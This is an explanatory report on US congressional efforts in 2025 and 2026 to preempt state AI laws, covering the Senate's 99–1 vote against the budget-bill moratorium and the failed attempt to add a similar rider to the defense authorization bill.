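# Members of Congress who objected to AI preemption in the defense bill

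## How a ban on state AI laws came to be proposed for the defense bill

In November 2025, Republican leaders in the US House of Representatives, with President Donald Trump's support, tried to use the annual defense policy bill to override state laws on artificial intelligence. Members of both parties objected, some to the policy itself and others to putting it in a defense bill, and by early December the leaders had given up on using that bill. The Senate had voted 99–1 in July to remove a similar measure from a budget bill.

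### Preemption, with and without a federal standard

Preemption means that federal law overrides state law on the same subject. Supporters of a ban on state AI laws needed a bill because a president cannot preempt those laws without Congress, as Travis Hall of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a nonprofit that opposed the ban, explained in Government Technology's *White House Continues Push for AI Regulations Ban*.

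A preemption bill can set national rules for AI that displace state rules on the same matters, so that companies answer to one set of obligations. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, proposed a draft of this kind in June 2026 that would regulate AI and override some state laws, according to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026). A moratorium instead bars states from enforcing their AI laws for a set number of years, and it need not put any federal rule in their place. The measure in the 2025 budget bill was a moratorium that began as a ten-year ban. Its backers later cut it to five years and confined it to states seeking federal broadband grants, according to Lima-Strong's *It's Back. Congress Gears Up for Year-End Fight Over Moratorium on AI Laws* (2025).

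Several lawmakers who opposed a moratorium were open to a federal standard. Senator Brian Schatz, a Hawaii Democrat, told reporters that "it would be one thing" to establish federal rules that preempted the states, but in November 2025 he saw an instruction to the states to do nothing "until we figure it out." Representative Rob Wittman, a Virginia Republican, sympathized with companies facing a "patchwork quilt" of state rules, but he did not want to remove those rules without "a really thoughtful framework" to replace them. No such framework existed, and Lima-Strong thought one was unlikely in the near term.

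### How Congress makes the defense bill

Every year Congress passes a National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), which sets policy for the Defense Department and authorizes its spending. Separate appropriations bills provide the money. The act for fiscal year 2025 ran to 794 pages. It was the 64th in a row, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025) on navigating the NDAA.

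That record makes the NDAA a must-pass bill, one that Congress is expected to enact whatever else fails, so it attracts riders, which are provisions on unrelated subjects. By December it was also one of the few bills still moving through Congress. In Bloomberg Government's *Year-End Defense Bill Lures Lobbyists Looking to Hitch a Ride* (2025), Adam Kovacevich, head of the tech lobbying group Chamber of Progress, called it "the last train leaving the station in 2025." Most of the successful federal lawmaking on AI since late 2022 has gone through the NDAA, according to Kraus (2026), in *Latest NDAA Supports AI Safety, Innovation, and China Decoupling*. But the provisions he describes mostly concern how the military and the intelligence agencies use AI, or American dealings with China. A ban on enforcing state rules about chatbots or hiring software is much less related to defense.

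The process starts around February with the president's budget request. The House and Senate Armed Services Committees hold hearings, and each then drafts and amends its own version in a session called a markup. Members can add a rider at this point. But in the House, a member whose amendment touches another committee's subject must typically bring a letter from that committee's chair waiving the right to review the bill, according to a companion *Defense Primer* (2025) on the NDAA process. For fiscal 2026, the House committee approved its version 55–2 and the Senate committee 26–1, both in July 2025.

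Each chamber then debates its version on the floor, sometimes with more than a hundred amendments, and members can vote on a rider by itself. The House passed its bill 231–196 on September 10 and the Senate passed its own 77–20 on October 9, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2026 NDAA* (2026). Neither bill contained AI preemption.

The two chambers must then agree on a single text. Traditionally they appoint a conference committee, but for fiscal 2026, as in several recent years, they relied on informal talks among the "Big Four" (the chairs of the two Armed Services Committees and their ranking members, the senior members of the minority party). In 2025 these were Representatives Mike Rogers of Alabama and Adam Smith of Washington and Senators Roger Wicker of Mississippi and Jack Reed of Rhode Island. Staff do much of the talking, according to Roll Call's *Lawmakers eye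 moving quickly on NDAA after November return* (2024), which described the method a year earlier.

When the four cannot settle a dispute, often because the subject belongs to another committee, it goes to the party leaders of each chamber. In November 2025, Wittman said that the Armed Services issues were "just about finished" and that the remaining ones fell under other committees, mostly in the Senate, according to Breaking Defense's *NDAA on track for mid-December* (2025). Duball's *Renewed push to preempt US state AI laws gains steam* quotes Reed calling the AI question "one of those issues that probably go up to the leadership."

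A late rider is most likely to succeed during these closing talks. If the leaders of both chambers accept it, it becomes part of the compromise, which members vote on as a whole. A conference report cannot be amended on the floor. The fiscal 2026 agreement took a different legal form, a House amendment to an unrelated Senate bill, but the Senate also approved it without changes. To oppose one rider, a member would have had to vote against the whole package, including a military pay raise. Lima-Strong noted another possible route, a separate floor amendment in December, which would have put the measure to its own vote.

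The closing talks also gave opponents some leverage. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so Republicans could not pass the NDAA without Democrats, and two of the Big Four were Democrats. Reed called the AI measure a giveaway to large technology companies. Rogers, a Republican, also opposed it because the committees responsible for AI had not agreed to it.

### November and December 2025

The talks were almost over when the AI proposal surfaced. On November 12, Rogers said negotiators were "very close" to resolving everything, according to Bloomberg Government's *Defense Policy Bill on Track for House Vote in December* (2025). On November 17, House Majority Leader Steve Scalise, a Louisiana Republican, told the newsletter Punchbowl News that House leaders were considering adding a ban on state AI laws to the NDAA. Schatz called the idea "a poison pill" the same day.

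Trump endorsed the proposal on the evening of November 18. "Put it in the NDAA, or pass a separate Bill," he wrote on Truth Social, in a post that Quinlan quoted in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (2025). Bloomberg Government's *Trump Seeks to Halt State AI Rules Vilified by Tech Industry* (2025) reported, citing people familiar with the discussions, that Scalise and David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, were privately leading the drive.

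Members of Congress showed little enthusiasm for the proposal from the start. On November 20, Wicker said he had not "been focusing on" the issue, and Wittman predicted that the provision would be "out" of the bill. A draft executive order against state AI laws had leaked the day before. The order gave the White House an alternative to the provision, but officials had put it on hold by November 21, according to a Reuters report that the Washington Examiner cited in *AI regulation ban eludes White House despite defense bill push*.

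The argument continued through the Thanksgiving recess. Everett's *Fight over state-level AI rules heats up in Congress* (2025) reported on December 1 that House Republican leaders still wanted the provision at Trump's request, but that congressional leaders would not let it block the defense bill. On December 2 Senate Majority Leader John Thune said that the White House was working with members of both chambers on something that "preserves states' rights," and that "both sides are kind of dug in." The same day Scalise conceded to reporters that the NDAA "wasn't the best place" for preemption, though he said Republicans were "still looking at other places," according to a Bloomberg story in Insurance Journal (2025). PYMNTS's *State AI Moratorium Dropped From Defense Authorization Bill* (2025) also quotes him describing preemption as something for which "you have to build a separate coalition,"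 which comes close to an admission that the coalition for the defense bill did not want it.

Negotiators had planned to release the final text on Thursday, December 4, but other disputes, over fertility treatment for service members, a housing package and limits on American investment in China, delayed it. By then House leaders had dropped the AI measure, according to the Washington Examiner's *IVF, China, and housing*. The text released on the evening of Sunday, December 7, did not include the measure. The House approved the bill 312–112 on December 10, and the Senate approved it 77–20 on December 17. Trump signed it the next day.

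### A rider without a text

No one published the wording of the rider. In the week the plan became known, MacKenzie wrote in *Last-Minute AI Law Preemption May Sneak into the NDAA* that neither the text nor any outline of its scope or length was public. MacKenzie was writing for Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that campaigned against the rider. It was still unclear what the text would have been when Scalise gave up, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Scalise* (2025).

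Secondhand accounts differ on what the proposal would have done. Bloomberg Government's sources spoke in November of preempting "some" state laws. Axios' *What Trump could do next on state AI laws* (2025) describes a proposal that would have overridden most state AI laws without adding any federal framework. The Bloomberg story in Insurance Journal mentions proposals that would have replaced state rules with a narrow set of federal standards. The simplest explanation is that several drafts were circulating. If so, Trump's call for a single federal standard may have matched only some of them, and there is no way to tell how much state law the final version would have displaced.

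PYMNTS reported that leaders had been forced for the second time to "strip" the provision from a larger bill. That is accurate for the budget bill in July, but in December neither chamber's NDAA contained the provision, and an attempt to add it during the final talks failed. By contrast, the House-passed bill did contain a proposal for an annual Pentagon report on the military power of drug cartels, which negotiators removed, according to the House Armed Services Committee Democrats' *FY26 NDAA Highlights*. The explanatory statement that accompanies a final NDAA has a section for provisions "not adopted," but it covers only provisions that were in the House or Senate version, so the AI provision would probably not be listed there.

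*Republicans drop Trump-ordered block on state AI laws from defense bill* (Belanger, 2025) described a measure that would have blocked state AI laws for a decade, as the original moratorium in the budget bill would have done. Without a published text, nobody can confirm that the NDAA version would have lasted that long.

### The supporters' case and the executive order

Supporters argued chiefly that fifty different sets of state rules would make AI needlessly hard to build and sell. Trump asked for "one Federal Standard instead of a patchwork of 50 State Regulatory Regimes," and later said the burden falls hardest on start-ups. The complaint had some substance, since state legislators introduced more than 1,000 AI-related bills in 2025, by Quinlan's account. Meta, OpenAI, Google and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz argued for a federal standard that would preempt state rules.

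Scalise emphasized investment, saying that companies were committing $5 billion, $10 billion or $20 billion at a time and that he wanted the money spent in America. He feared that states like California would "wreck" AI innovation, as he thought Europe had done with its own. Trump tied the issue to national security, warning that China would "easily catch us" if the patchwork of state laws remained.

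The patchwork argument persuaded even some opponents of the rider, including Wittman. But it supports a common rulebook, which a moratorium alone would not have provided. The investment argument was a forecast, since the harm Trump and Scalise described had mostly not yet happened. States had already enacted hundreds of AI laws when Trump, in his own post, credited AI investment with making the US economy the "HOTTEST" in the world.

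The fullest official statement of the case for preemption came after the defeat in Congress. Trump announced a "ONE RULE" executive order on December 8, the morning after the NDAA text appeared, and signed it on December 11. In the order, the White House's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), he added the complaints that some states force ideological bias into AI models, citing a Colorado law against "algorithmic discrimination", and that some violate the Constitution by regulating conduct beyond their borders. Hall had observed in November that AI companies were free to bring such constitutional challenges themselves and had not done so.

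Trump gave the attorney general 30 days to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The Commerce Department had 90 days to identify "onerous" state laws and to make states with such laws ineligible for certain federal broadband money, as far as the law allowed. He also told the Federal Communications Commission and the Federal Trade Commission to look for grounds on which existing federal powers might preempt state rules.

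These measures could not do what a statute would have done, and Trump wrote in the order that his administration "must act with the Congress" to get a national standard. He directed his advisers to draft a bill that would preempt conflicting state laws but spare those on child safety, data center infrastructure and the states' own use of AI. ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026), an Associated Press report, said that six months later the White House had given no sign of suing a state over its AI law or withholding money under the order, and that states were introducing more AI bills than the year before.

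## The Senate's 99–1 vote of July 2025 and what it showed

The moratorium that the Senate rejected in July 2025 began in the House as part of the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, President Trump's package of tax and spending cuts. The act was a reconciliation bill, a kind of budget bill that can pass the Senate by simple majority. Republicans held 53 of the 100 seats, so they could pass it without Democratic votes.

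The House version barred states from enforcing their own rules on AI and automated decision systems for ten years, with narrow exceptions, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation's *AI Law Preemption Report* (2025). In *AI Civil Rights Act* (2025), a June 3 floor speech, Oregon Democrat Merkley complained that House Republicans had buried the ban nearly 300 pages into the bill and had no plan of their own for the risks of AI.

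### From a ban to a funding condition

A direct ban was unlikely to survive the Senate's Byrd Rule, which limits reconciliation bills to provisions directly related to spending and revenue. Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, therefore rewrote it as a condition on federal money. His first text, released on June 5, withheld broadband subsidies from states that regulated AI. By June 23 the bill offered $500 million in new money for broadband and AI infrastructure, and the moratorium had become a "temporary pause," as Axios (2025) reported. States that wanted the new money would have to stop enforcing their AI laws.

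The Senate parliamentarian, who advises on whether provisions comply with the rules, approved that version. The parliamentarian then told Cruz to rewrite it, according to a Bloomberg story cited by the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank that opposed the measure. On June 27 the parliamentarian confirmed that the provision complied.

Much of the dispute concerned an older and far larger program, the $42.45 billion Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment program (BEAD), which was created to extend internet service. The Commerce Department had already committed all of the money to states and territories, but they still needed federal approval to spend it. Cruz maintained that his provision put only the new $500 million at risk. Maria Cantwell of Washington, the committee's ranking member, said it threatened the whole program.

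The disagreement was over a clause that let the department take back grants from states that broke the moratorium. Bullock and Arnold (2025), in *The AI Moratorium*, a commentary for the Institute for Law & AI, pointed out that this clause covered a state's "grant funds" in general. A state that accepted even a small share of the $500 million and later enforced a forbidden law, perhaps by mistake, could lose its entire BEAD award. They thought a state that refused the new money might also be at risk, because if the department took back the state's grant for another reason, such as poor performance, the department could attach the moratorium before paying the money out again.

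A Senate Commerce Committee paper supporting Cantwell's position used Utah as an example. The department could cancel Utah's $317 million and offer it back with the moratorium as a condition. If Utah declined, the money could go only to states that had certified a ten-year pause.

Cruz's office answered that taking the new money was voluntary and that only states that accepted it could lose existing funds, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Cruz, Cantwell Still at Odds on AI Moratorium and BEAD Funding* (2025). Both sides agreed that a state could lose old money by taking new money and then breaking the terms. They disagreed about whether a state could safely decline the new money. Cantwell's office argued that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick could refuse to approve a state's broadband plan until the state accepted the new funds.

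The funding condition got the moratorium past the Byrd Rule, but Cruz also lost support because of it. Axios reported that some Republicans objected to putting popular internet grants at risk, as well as to overriding state laws they considered valuable.

### The Blackburn–Cruz deal

Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee was the measure's most prominent Republican opponent. Her state had passed the ELVIS Act in 2024 to stop companies from using AI to copy musicians' voices without consent. On June 25 she wrote to Majority Leader John Thune to oppose the moratorium, and Josh Hawley of Missouri also signed, people familiar with the letter told The Texas Tribune (2025).

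On Sunday, June 29, Blackburn and Cruz announced a compromise. It cut the moratorium from ten years to five and listed kinds of state law it was supposed to spare, including laws on children's online safety, child sexual abuse material, and the use of a person's name, image, voice or likeness. Blackburn said she was "pleased" with the change and dropped her plan to strike the provision.

Amendment 2602, which contained the deal, treated the listed laws as examples of "generally applicable" laws, meaning laws that are not specifically about AI. It exempted such laws only where they could address AI systems "without undue or disproportionate burden" (Congressional Record, 2025).

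That wording may have defeated the purpose of the deal. In a second commentary, published on the night of the announcement, Arnold and Bullock (2025) argued that the ELVIS Act would probably fail the burden test, because it applies almost exclusively to AI and nearly all of its burden falls on AI companies. They saw two reasons to think the test did not apply only to the last item on the list, judge-made common law. A comma came before the phrase setting out the test, and common law, being general by nature, was unlikely to burden AI disproportionately in the first place.

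Even if a court would prefer the narrower reading, a state might have to go to court to find out. The two lawyers thought private companies could probably sue to stop a state from enforcing its law, since courts had allowed such suits under a similarly worded ban on state regulation of airlines. In *Two Byrd Rule Problems With the AI Moratorium* (2025), they argued that this was also a procedural flaw, because a company's right to sue could not count as a condition of a grant to a state. They added that the parliamentarian did not appear to have ruled on the point.

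Supporters thought critics were reading too much into the phrase. The R Street Institute's *The Blackburn-Cruz AI Regulatory Pause Compromise Offers a Path Forward* described the new language as simply naming a few kinds of general law that the moratorium would not affect. That describes the list fairly but does not answer the objection about the ELVIS Act, which is hard to call a general law.

Cantwell said the compromise did "nothing to protect kids or consumers." Child safety advocates, Republican governors and many House Republicans also complained, according to the Daily Caller News Foundation's *Senate Scraps Controversial AI Moratorium In Overnight Voting Session*. Blackburn abandoned the deal less than a day after making it. She said on Monday that its language was "not acceptable to those who need these protections the most."

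### Amendment 2814

Cantwell and Ed Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, had already filed an amendment to remove the provision. After the deal collapsed, Blackburn approached Cantwell about a bipartisan version, according to Cantwell's office. Privacy Daily's *State Lawmakers Renew Bipartisan AI Effort After Moratorium Fails in Senate* reported that Susan Collins, a Maine Republican, also joined as a sponsor. The operative text of amendment 2814, "Strike section 40012," removed both the moratorium and the $500 million.

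The Senate reached the vote before dawn on Tuesday, July 1, during a session of amendment votes that lasted more than a day. Cruz spoke at 4:04 a.m. He said that Trump had called the compromise "a terrific agreement" and that it would have passed easily if "the other side" had not backed out. He blamed China, Governor Gavin Newsom of California and left-wing groups, among others. Brown and O'Brien (2025) noted in *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states* that he did not mention the many Republican governors, attorneys general and state legislators who had opposed the moratorium.

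Cruz then withdrew the compromise and suggested that the Senate adopt Blackburn's amendment by voice vote, which would have left no record of how anyone voted. He said many of his colleagues "would prefer not to vote on this matter." Blackburn argued that Congress had failed to pass laws on online privacy or AI copies of people's voices and faces, while the states had acted. She asked for a recorded vote. It began at 4:09, and the Senate adopted the amendment 99–1 at 4:24, according to the Senate Press Gallery's log (2025). Only Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, voted against it.

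Cruz had withdrawn the compromise, so the senators struck the ten-year version of the provision. They never voted on the five-year moratorium or its exemptions.

### How many senators opposed the moratorium?

The 99 included Cruz, who had spent weeks trying to pass the measure and had offered a five-year version of it minutes before the vote. Mike Rounds of South Dakota, who supported the moratorium, also voted with the 99 and told Privacy Daily that the final text was "simply not workable." So not all 99 senators opposed preemption, or even a moratorium.

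Opponents needed far fewer than 99 votes to strike the provision. If all 47 Democrats (including two independents who sit with them) voted to strike it, they needed four Republicans for a majority of 51. Three would have produced a tie, and an amendment fails on a tie. Later that morning, Democrats lost two other amendments 50–50, one on aviation safety and one on the White House budget office, each with three Republicans on their side.

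Five Republicans had publicly opposed the moratorium before the vote. On June 27, The Texas Tribune named Blackburn, Hawley, Rand Paul of Kentucky and Ron Johnson of Wisconsin as the moratorium's most ardent Republican opponents. Paul said he would support an amendment to remove it, and Hawley promised to force the issue on the floor if necessary. Collins joined them on June 30. Privacy Daily counted "at least four" that night and left out Johnson. John Cornyn of Texas had worried about the effect on his state's new AI law but had not committed to removing the provision.

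The votes of the five declared Republican opponents and every Democrat would have been enough to strike the provision, 52–48, or 51–49 without Johnson. Another 47 Republicans who had not been among the declared opponents voted to strike it.

The deal with Blackburn mattered so much to Cruz because without her, until Collins came out against the provision, opponents had only three declared Republicans, one fewer than they needed. Jim Steyer, head of the children's advocacy group Common Sense Media, said afterward that the moratorium had looked as though it might survive "just hours earlier."

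*AI Moratorium Stripped From BBB*, a blog post by an opponent of the moratorium, quotes an insider's explanation of the lopsided vote from Neil Chilson, who supported the moratorium. Chilson wrote that Republican leaders wanted a 100–0 vote to reunite their party after Blackburn left the deal, and that a unanimous result would show that it "wasn't the real count." He considered the outcome a very close win for the moratorium's opponents.

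Chilson had an interest in playing down a defeat, but the rest of the night's record mostly supports him. Republican leaders could lose only three of their own votes on the budget bill, which passed 51–50 at 12:02 p.m. with Vice President JD Vance breaking the tie. The AI provision had made some conservatives reluctant to vote for the bill, so leaders had a strong reason to settle the dispute quickly. Cruz's proposal for a voice vote, which would have produced no count, fits Chilson's account less well. The 99–1 roll call may have been a fallback after Blackburn insisted on a recorded vote.

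Another explanation is that, once the provision was sure to lose, no senator wanted to be on record defending it. Both explanations could be true, and under either one the 99 votes overstate the opposition. But that doesn't mean a majority privately supported the moratorium. Cruz had Trump's support and needed only 50 votes to keep it in the bill, yet he chose not to contest the amendment, probably because he expected to lose.

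Tillis's vote is weak evidence of support for the moratorium. Chilson said Tillis had hardly been involved in the issue. Tillis had just announced that he would not run again, and he opposed the budget bill as a whole. The blog post's claim that he was voting against every amendment on principle is not quite right, because about two and a half hours earlier he and every other Republican had voted to waive a budget rule for an amendment about teachers.

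### The vote as an argument

In *On AI, Congress Just Provided a Huge Win for Children* (2025), published on July 7, Blackburn called the near-unanimous vote rare and attributed it to the harm a moratorium could do. But she defended the states' right to act only "until Congress passes federally preemptive legislation" on children's safety, copied voices and likenesses, and privacy. Cantwell said the vote would let senators work on a national framework. Two of the amendment's sponsors were thus open to federal AI rules, and Blackburn was explicitly open to rules that would override state law.

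When House leaders tried to add preemption to the defense bill in November, opponents brought up the vote again. In a letter urging fellow Democrats to oppose any defense bill containing the moratorium, Markey and Warren (2025) wrote that the Senate had already "overwhelmingly defeated" the provision. No one could verify that it was the same provision, since the new rider had no public text and the July measure had applied only to states that took federal money. The vote still helped opponents because fifty-two Republicans had gone on record against a moratorium, whatever their reasons, and any who accepted a similar one in the defense bill would have had to explain the difference.

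Supporters continued to pursue preemption after the July vote. Representative Brett Guthrie of Kentucky, the Republican chair of the House Energy and Commerce Committee, promised to keep working on it, saying "hopefully we're gonna have to have state preemption in the end," according to Inside Privacy. In Route Fifty's *AI moratorium was never a ‘long-term solution,’ lawmaker says* (2026), Obernolte said the moratorium was meant to show that the federal government needed to act before conflicting state laws multiplied. He wanted preemption and federal regulation to arrive together, and hoped Congress could skip the moratorium.

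## Objections to using the defense bill

Mike Rogers, the Alabama Republican who chairs the House Armed Services Committee, opposed the AI rider without saying whether he thought states should regulate AI. "I'm going to be opposed to that," he told Politico the week Trump endorsed the plan. He said that negotiators had historically accepted an outside measure once the "four corners" of the committees of jurisdiction had approved it, and he understood that they had not approved this one.

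### The four-corners custom

The committees of jurisdiction are the House and Senate committees responsible for a subject, and the four corners are their chairs and ranking members. The four are normally two Republicans and two Democrats, so a rider they all support is unlikely to lose the defense bill many votes. The custom of requiring their support also protects the committees, because without it a sponsor who could not get a bill through the responsible committee could take it to the defense negotiators, who know less about the subject and are usually in a hurry.

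The committees responsible for AI preemption were chiefly Senate Commerce and House Energy and Commerce. Ted Cruz, the Senate Commerce chair, wanted preemption, and The Daily Signal, citing Axios, reported that he and Scalise were promoting it to colleagues in November. Maria Cantwell, the ranking member, had co-sponsored the amendment that removed the moratorium in July.

The Future of Life Institute's *The Staffer's Guide to Artificial Intelligence (AI) Policy* (2026) lists Brett Guthrie of Kentucky as chair and Frank Pallone of New Jersey as ranking member on the House side. Guthrie had said in July that he hoped for preemption eventually. It is unclear what either man thought of this rider.

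Rogers did not say who objected, but Cantwell's record makes her the most likely objector. Under the custom, her refusal alone would have been enough to block the rider. Cruz and Guthrie could not have met Rogers's condition by themselves, no matter how many Republicans agreed with them. Cantwell was open to a national framework, so she might have accepted a rider that contained federal rules, but she would almost certainly have rejected a bare moratorium.

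Rogers's objection was conditional. If the four had reached an agreement, he would have had no stated reason left to object. Objecting this way also let him turn down a request from Trump without arguing about AI policy, though it would be a guess to say he chose it for that reason.

It was unclear whether Rogers could enforce his objection. Neither chamber's rules require the four corners to agree. Both chambers restrict adding subjects that neither of them passed, but those restrictions apply to formal conference reports, and the fiscal 2026 negotiators did not produce one. Rogers could refuse to put the provision in the text he was negotiating, but House leaders could try to overrule him. One of those leaders, Scalise, was the rider's main sponsor in the House.

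The short schedule helped Rogers, however. The Big Four first met on November 18, the day of Trump's post. That afternoon, Rogers said he was ready to file a finished bill the following week, and only a "narrow set of issues" remained, according to Bloomberg Government's *Top Republican Says Compromise Defense Policy Bill Out Next Week* (2025). The bill took almost three more weeks, but that was still a short time for four committee leaders to settle a question that had divided Congress since the spring.

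### Reed, Wicker, Smith and Thune

Jack Reed, the senior Democrat on the Senate Armed Services Committee, made the firmest promise of the four defense negotiators. He said he would "absolutely" try to keep the moratorium out of the year-end talks, according to Semafor's *Democrats fighting to preserve states' ability to regulate AI* (2025). He objected to the policy as well as the choice of bill, because he thought states had to lead while Congress could not agree on its own legislation. But he expected the negotiators to discuss the moratorium and then pass it to the party leaders.

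On November 26, Representative Doris Matsui (2025), a California Democrat, and her co-signers wrote to Speaker Mike Johnson, Senate Majority Leader John Thune and the two Democratic leaders, Hakeem Jeffries and Chuck Schumer. They expressed "strong opposition" to any attempt to bring back a moratorium through the NDAA.

Roger Wicker, the Republican chair of the Senate Armed Services Committee, did not make his position clear. He declined to comment to Semafor on November 19, and the next day said only that he had not been focusing on the issue. He did not join Rogers in opposing the rider, but he did not ask for it either, and its supporters badly needed a sponsor among the four negotiators.

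No public statement on the AI rider could be found from Adam Smith, the ranking member of House Armed Services. Punchbowl News' *Top defense Democrat opposes AI preemption in NDAA* quotes a "key Democratic leader" on the bill who called the provision "inappropriate." This leader could be either Smith or Reed. Reed is more likely, because Punchbowl filed the story under its Senate coverage and the Washington Examiner separately described him as objecting that the measure "inappropriately" diminished states' rights, though neither detail proves it.

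Smith did complain about other provisions and about how the House handled the bill. In September 2025, two months before the AI proposal surfaced, he objected that House leaders had not allowed meaningful debate on major disagreements with the administration but had made room for amendments on "divisive topics," according to House Armed Services Committee Democrats' *Smith Statement on Voting Against FY26 NDAA*. When Trump signed the final act in December, Smith thanked Rogers, Wicker and Reed and said it still contained provisions he had opposed, but he did not name those provisions or mention AI in that statement (House Armed Services Committee Democrats, *Smith Statement on the FY26 NDAA Being Signed Into Law*, 2025). These complaints do not show whether he opposed the rider.

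If Reed was right that the leaders would decide, Thune's view mattered more than that of any of the four negotiators. On December 2 he called the moratorium "controversial" and, when discussing its chances, said "We'll see," according to the Washington Examiner's *Thune casts doubt on AI moratorium pushed by White House*. He spoke about whether the two sides could reach a deal and did not invoke the four-corners custom. But the text was due two days later, and the moratorium was among the last obstacles to finishing it. Whatever Thune thought of the policy, a provision that still divided his colleagues that late was a risk to a bill he had to pass, and he had little reason to take it.

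### Democratic votes

House leaders had chosen a bill that gave Senate Democrats more power than they'd had in July. Unlike the budget bill, the NDAA needed 60 Senate votes, seven more than Republicans had.

One anonymous person familiar with the negotiations told Semafor that the moratorium was a "red line" for Democrats, though this could have been a bluff. On November 20, Senators Markey and Warren (2025) tried to turn that position into a public commitment by asking their Democratic colleagues to oppose any version of the NDAA that included the moratorium. They wrote that Democrats had "direct control over whether the AI moratorium is enacted into law."

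Even if every Republican voted for the bill, 41 of the 47 Democrats could block it. But the Senate had passed its own version in October with only 20 votes against, so opponents would have needed at least 21 more, many of them from senators who otherwise supported the bill. Each Republican who also refused to vote for it would have reduced the number of Democrats needed, and several Republicans had opposed the July moratorium.

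Asking for commitments early made sense because once the leaders had published a final text with the moratorium in it, each Democrat would have faced the choice separately and under pressure to pass the military pay raise. If 41 had committed beforehand, they could have persuaded Republican leaders not to include it. There is no sign that Markey and Warren collected that many pledges. They also predicted that the bill would probably contain "other poison pills," so some of those most willing to promise a no vote may have been inclined to vote no anyway.

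In the House, a supermajority of the Congressional Progressive Caucus (2025) voted to officially oppose attaching any language to that year's NDAA that would preempt state AI laws or impose a moratorium on them. This position was broader than Markey and Warren's letter because it also opposed a rider with federal standards. It was less of a threat, though, because the House can pass a bill by simple majority, and a vote against a provision does not commit members to vote against the whole bill.

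The leaders dropped the rider before it became clear how many Democrats would have carried out the threat. Senate leaders had reason to be cautious even if they doubted that there were 41 votes behind it, because a failed vote in mid-December would have left little time to pass another version before the end of the year.

### Other unrelated provisions in the 2026 bill

Representative Deborah Ross, a North Carolina Democrat, and her co-signers made a broader procedural objection than Rogers. They wanted Congress to consider AI legislation "through regular order and not as part of an unrelated legislative vehicle." Regular order is the usual process, in which a committee holds hearings on a bill and amends it before the full chamber votes.

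The NDAA carries unrelated law nearly every year. The fiscal 2026 act, for example, repealed sanctions on Syria that Congress had imposed through an earlier defense bill. Taken alone, Ross's objection is too broad, because disqualifying every rider unconnected to military policy would also rule out much of what Congress has passed this way.

Rogers's version is better supported, as the Syria repeal illustrates. Brian Mast, a Florida Republican, had been blocking the repeal as chair of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, which handles sanctions in that chamber. The Washington Examiner reported that negotiators agreed to the repeal in the week of November 17, after Mast dropped his objections. No list of who agreed has been published, so it is not certain that all four corners approved. But an objection from one of them was enough to hold up a measure the White House wanted.

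A second case is a housing package that the Senate had included in its version of the NDAA, which gave it a better claim to a place in the final bill than AI preemption ever had. The House and Senate were still negotiating over it in late November. The final text left it out, apparently because they had not agreed on terms, and Senate support was not enough without the House committee's agreement.

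The third example, the GAIN AI Act, fits less well. This proposal by Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, was also in the Senate's bill and would have required makers of advanced chips to serve American buyers before Chinese ones. Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, lobbied to have it removed, with the White House's support, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). It was dropped in the final talks. It is unclear whether the responsible committees had agreed to it, but the dispute was at least partly about the policy and Nvidia's money. Banks later told Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, that the company had spent $5 million fighting the GAIN AI Act.

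These cases suggest that a rider needs the committees' agreement, as the custom holds, but that a powerful opponent can still defeat it. They also help explain why the White House could help remove the chip measure but not add preemption in the same few weeks. In the closing talks, blocking a provision is much easier than adding one, because many people must consent to an addition and a single opponent may be enough to stop it.

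Unlike these measures, the AI rider had no published text, which left it open to further objection. Markey and Warren accused its backers of trying to "sneak" it into the bill at the last minute, and committee leaders could hardly approve a text that might not have existed in final form. This part of the procedural objection would have applied even if the NDAA were the natural place for AI law.

### The fiscal 2027 bill

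The next year's NDAA shows the custom working in favor of AI-related riders. There is no public sign that anyone tried to add preemption to it. Roll Call's *Fiscal 2027 NDAA approved by House Armed Services Committee* (2026) reports that the committee approved its version late on June 4, 2026, after arguments over the Iran war and Pentagon purchasing. On the same day, Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) described the Obernolte–Trahan draft, which would override some state laws for three years. The draft was a separate bill whose text others could criticize, and one safety group promptly complained that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

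Smith voted against the defense bill on the House floor, chiefly because of its cost. In a statement published by House Armed Services Committee Democrats, he also condemned "toxic, partisan amendments" that would preempt state and local laws "under the guise of military readiness." He made the statement months after the AI rider had failed and did not mention AI, but it is the closest he has come to a public view on using the NDAA to override state laws.

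A group of senators sought a different kind of legal protection for AI companies. Earlier in 2026 they secured a narrow exemption from antitrust law in the defense bill, according to *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026). Semafor illustrated the story with photographs of Banks and Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, who were presumably among the exemption's sponsors. It had probably dropped out of the bill by September, when Gold described it as something senators had "sought." Antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors, so an exemption could let AI companies coordinate in ways that might otherwise be illegal. It would not by itself have stopped states from enforcing their AI laws. Antitrust also falls to different committees, the House and Senate Judiciary Committees, and it is not known whether their leaders had agreed to the exemption.

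The main AI riders of 2026 concerned chips. Chow (2026) reported in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* that by mid-July there was a public move to add three export-control bills to the NDAA, and that the Chinese government had denounced it. The AI Overwatch Act would bar Nvidia and its competitors from selling their most powerful chips to China for at least 18 months, and would restrict Chinese companies' remote use of such chips in data centers abroad. The Chip Security Act would have the Commerce Department require location tracking or inventory checks for advanced chips shipped overseas. The MATCH Act would limit sales and servicing of the machines that make advanced chips.

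Tim Scott, a South Carolina Republican, chairs the Senate Banking Committee, which has jurisdiction over export controls. House and Senate leaders had agreed to include the three bills, and Scott's was the last approval they needed, according to Faisal. Scott gave it on December 3. It was the first time he had signaled support for the measures, according to a Politico story quoted in Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026).

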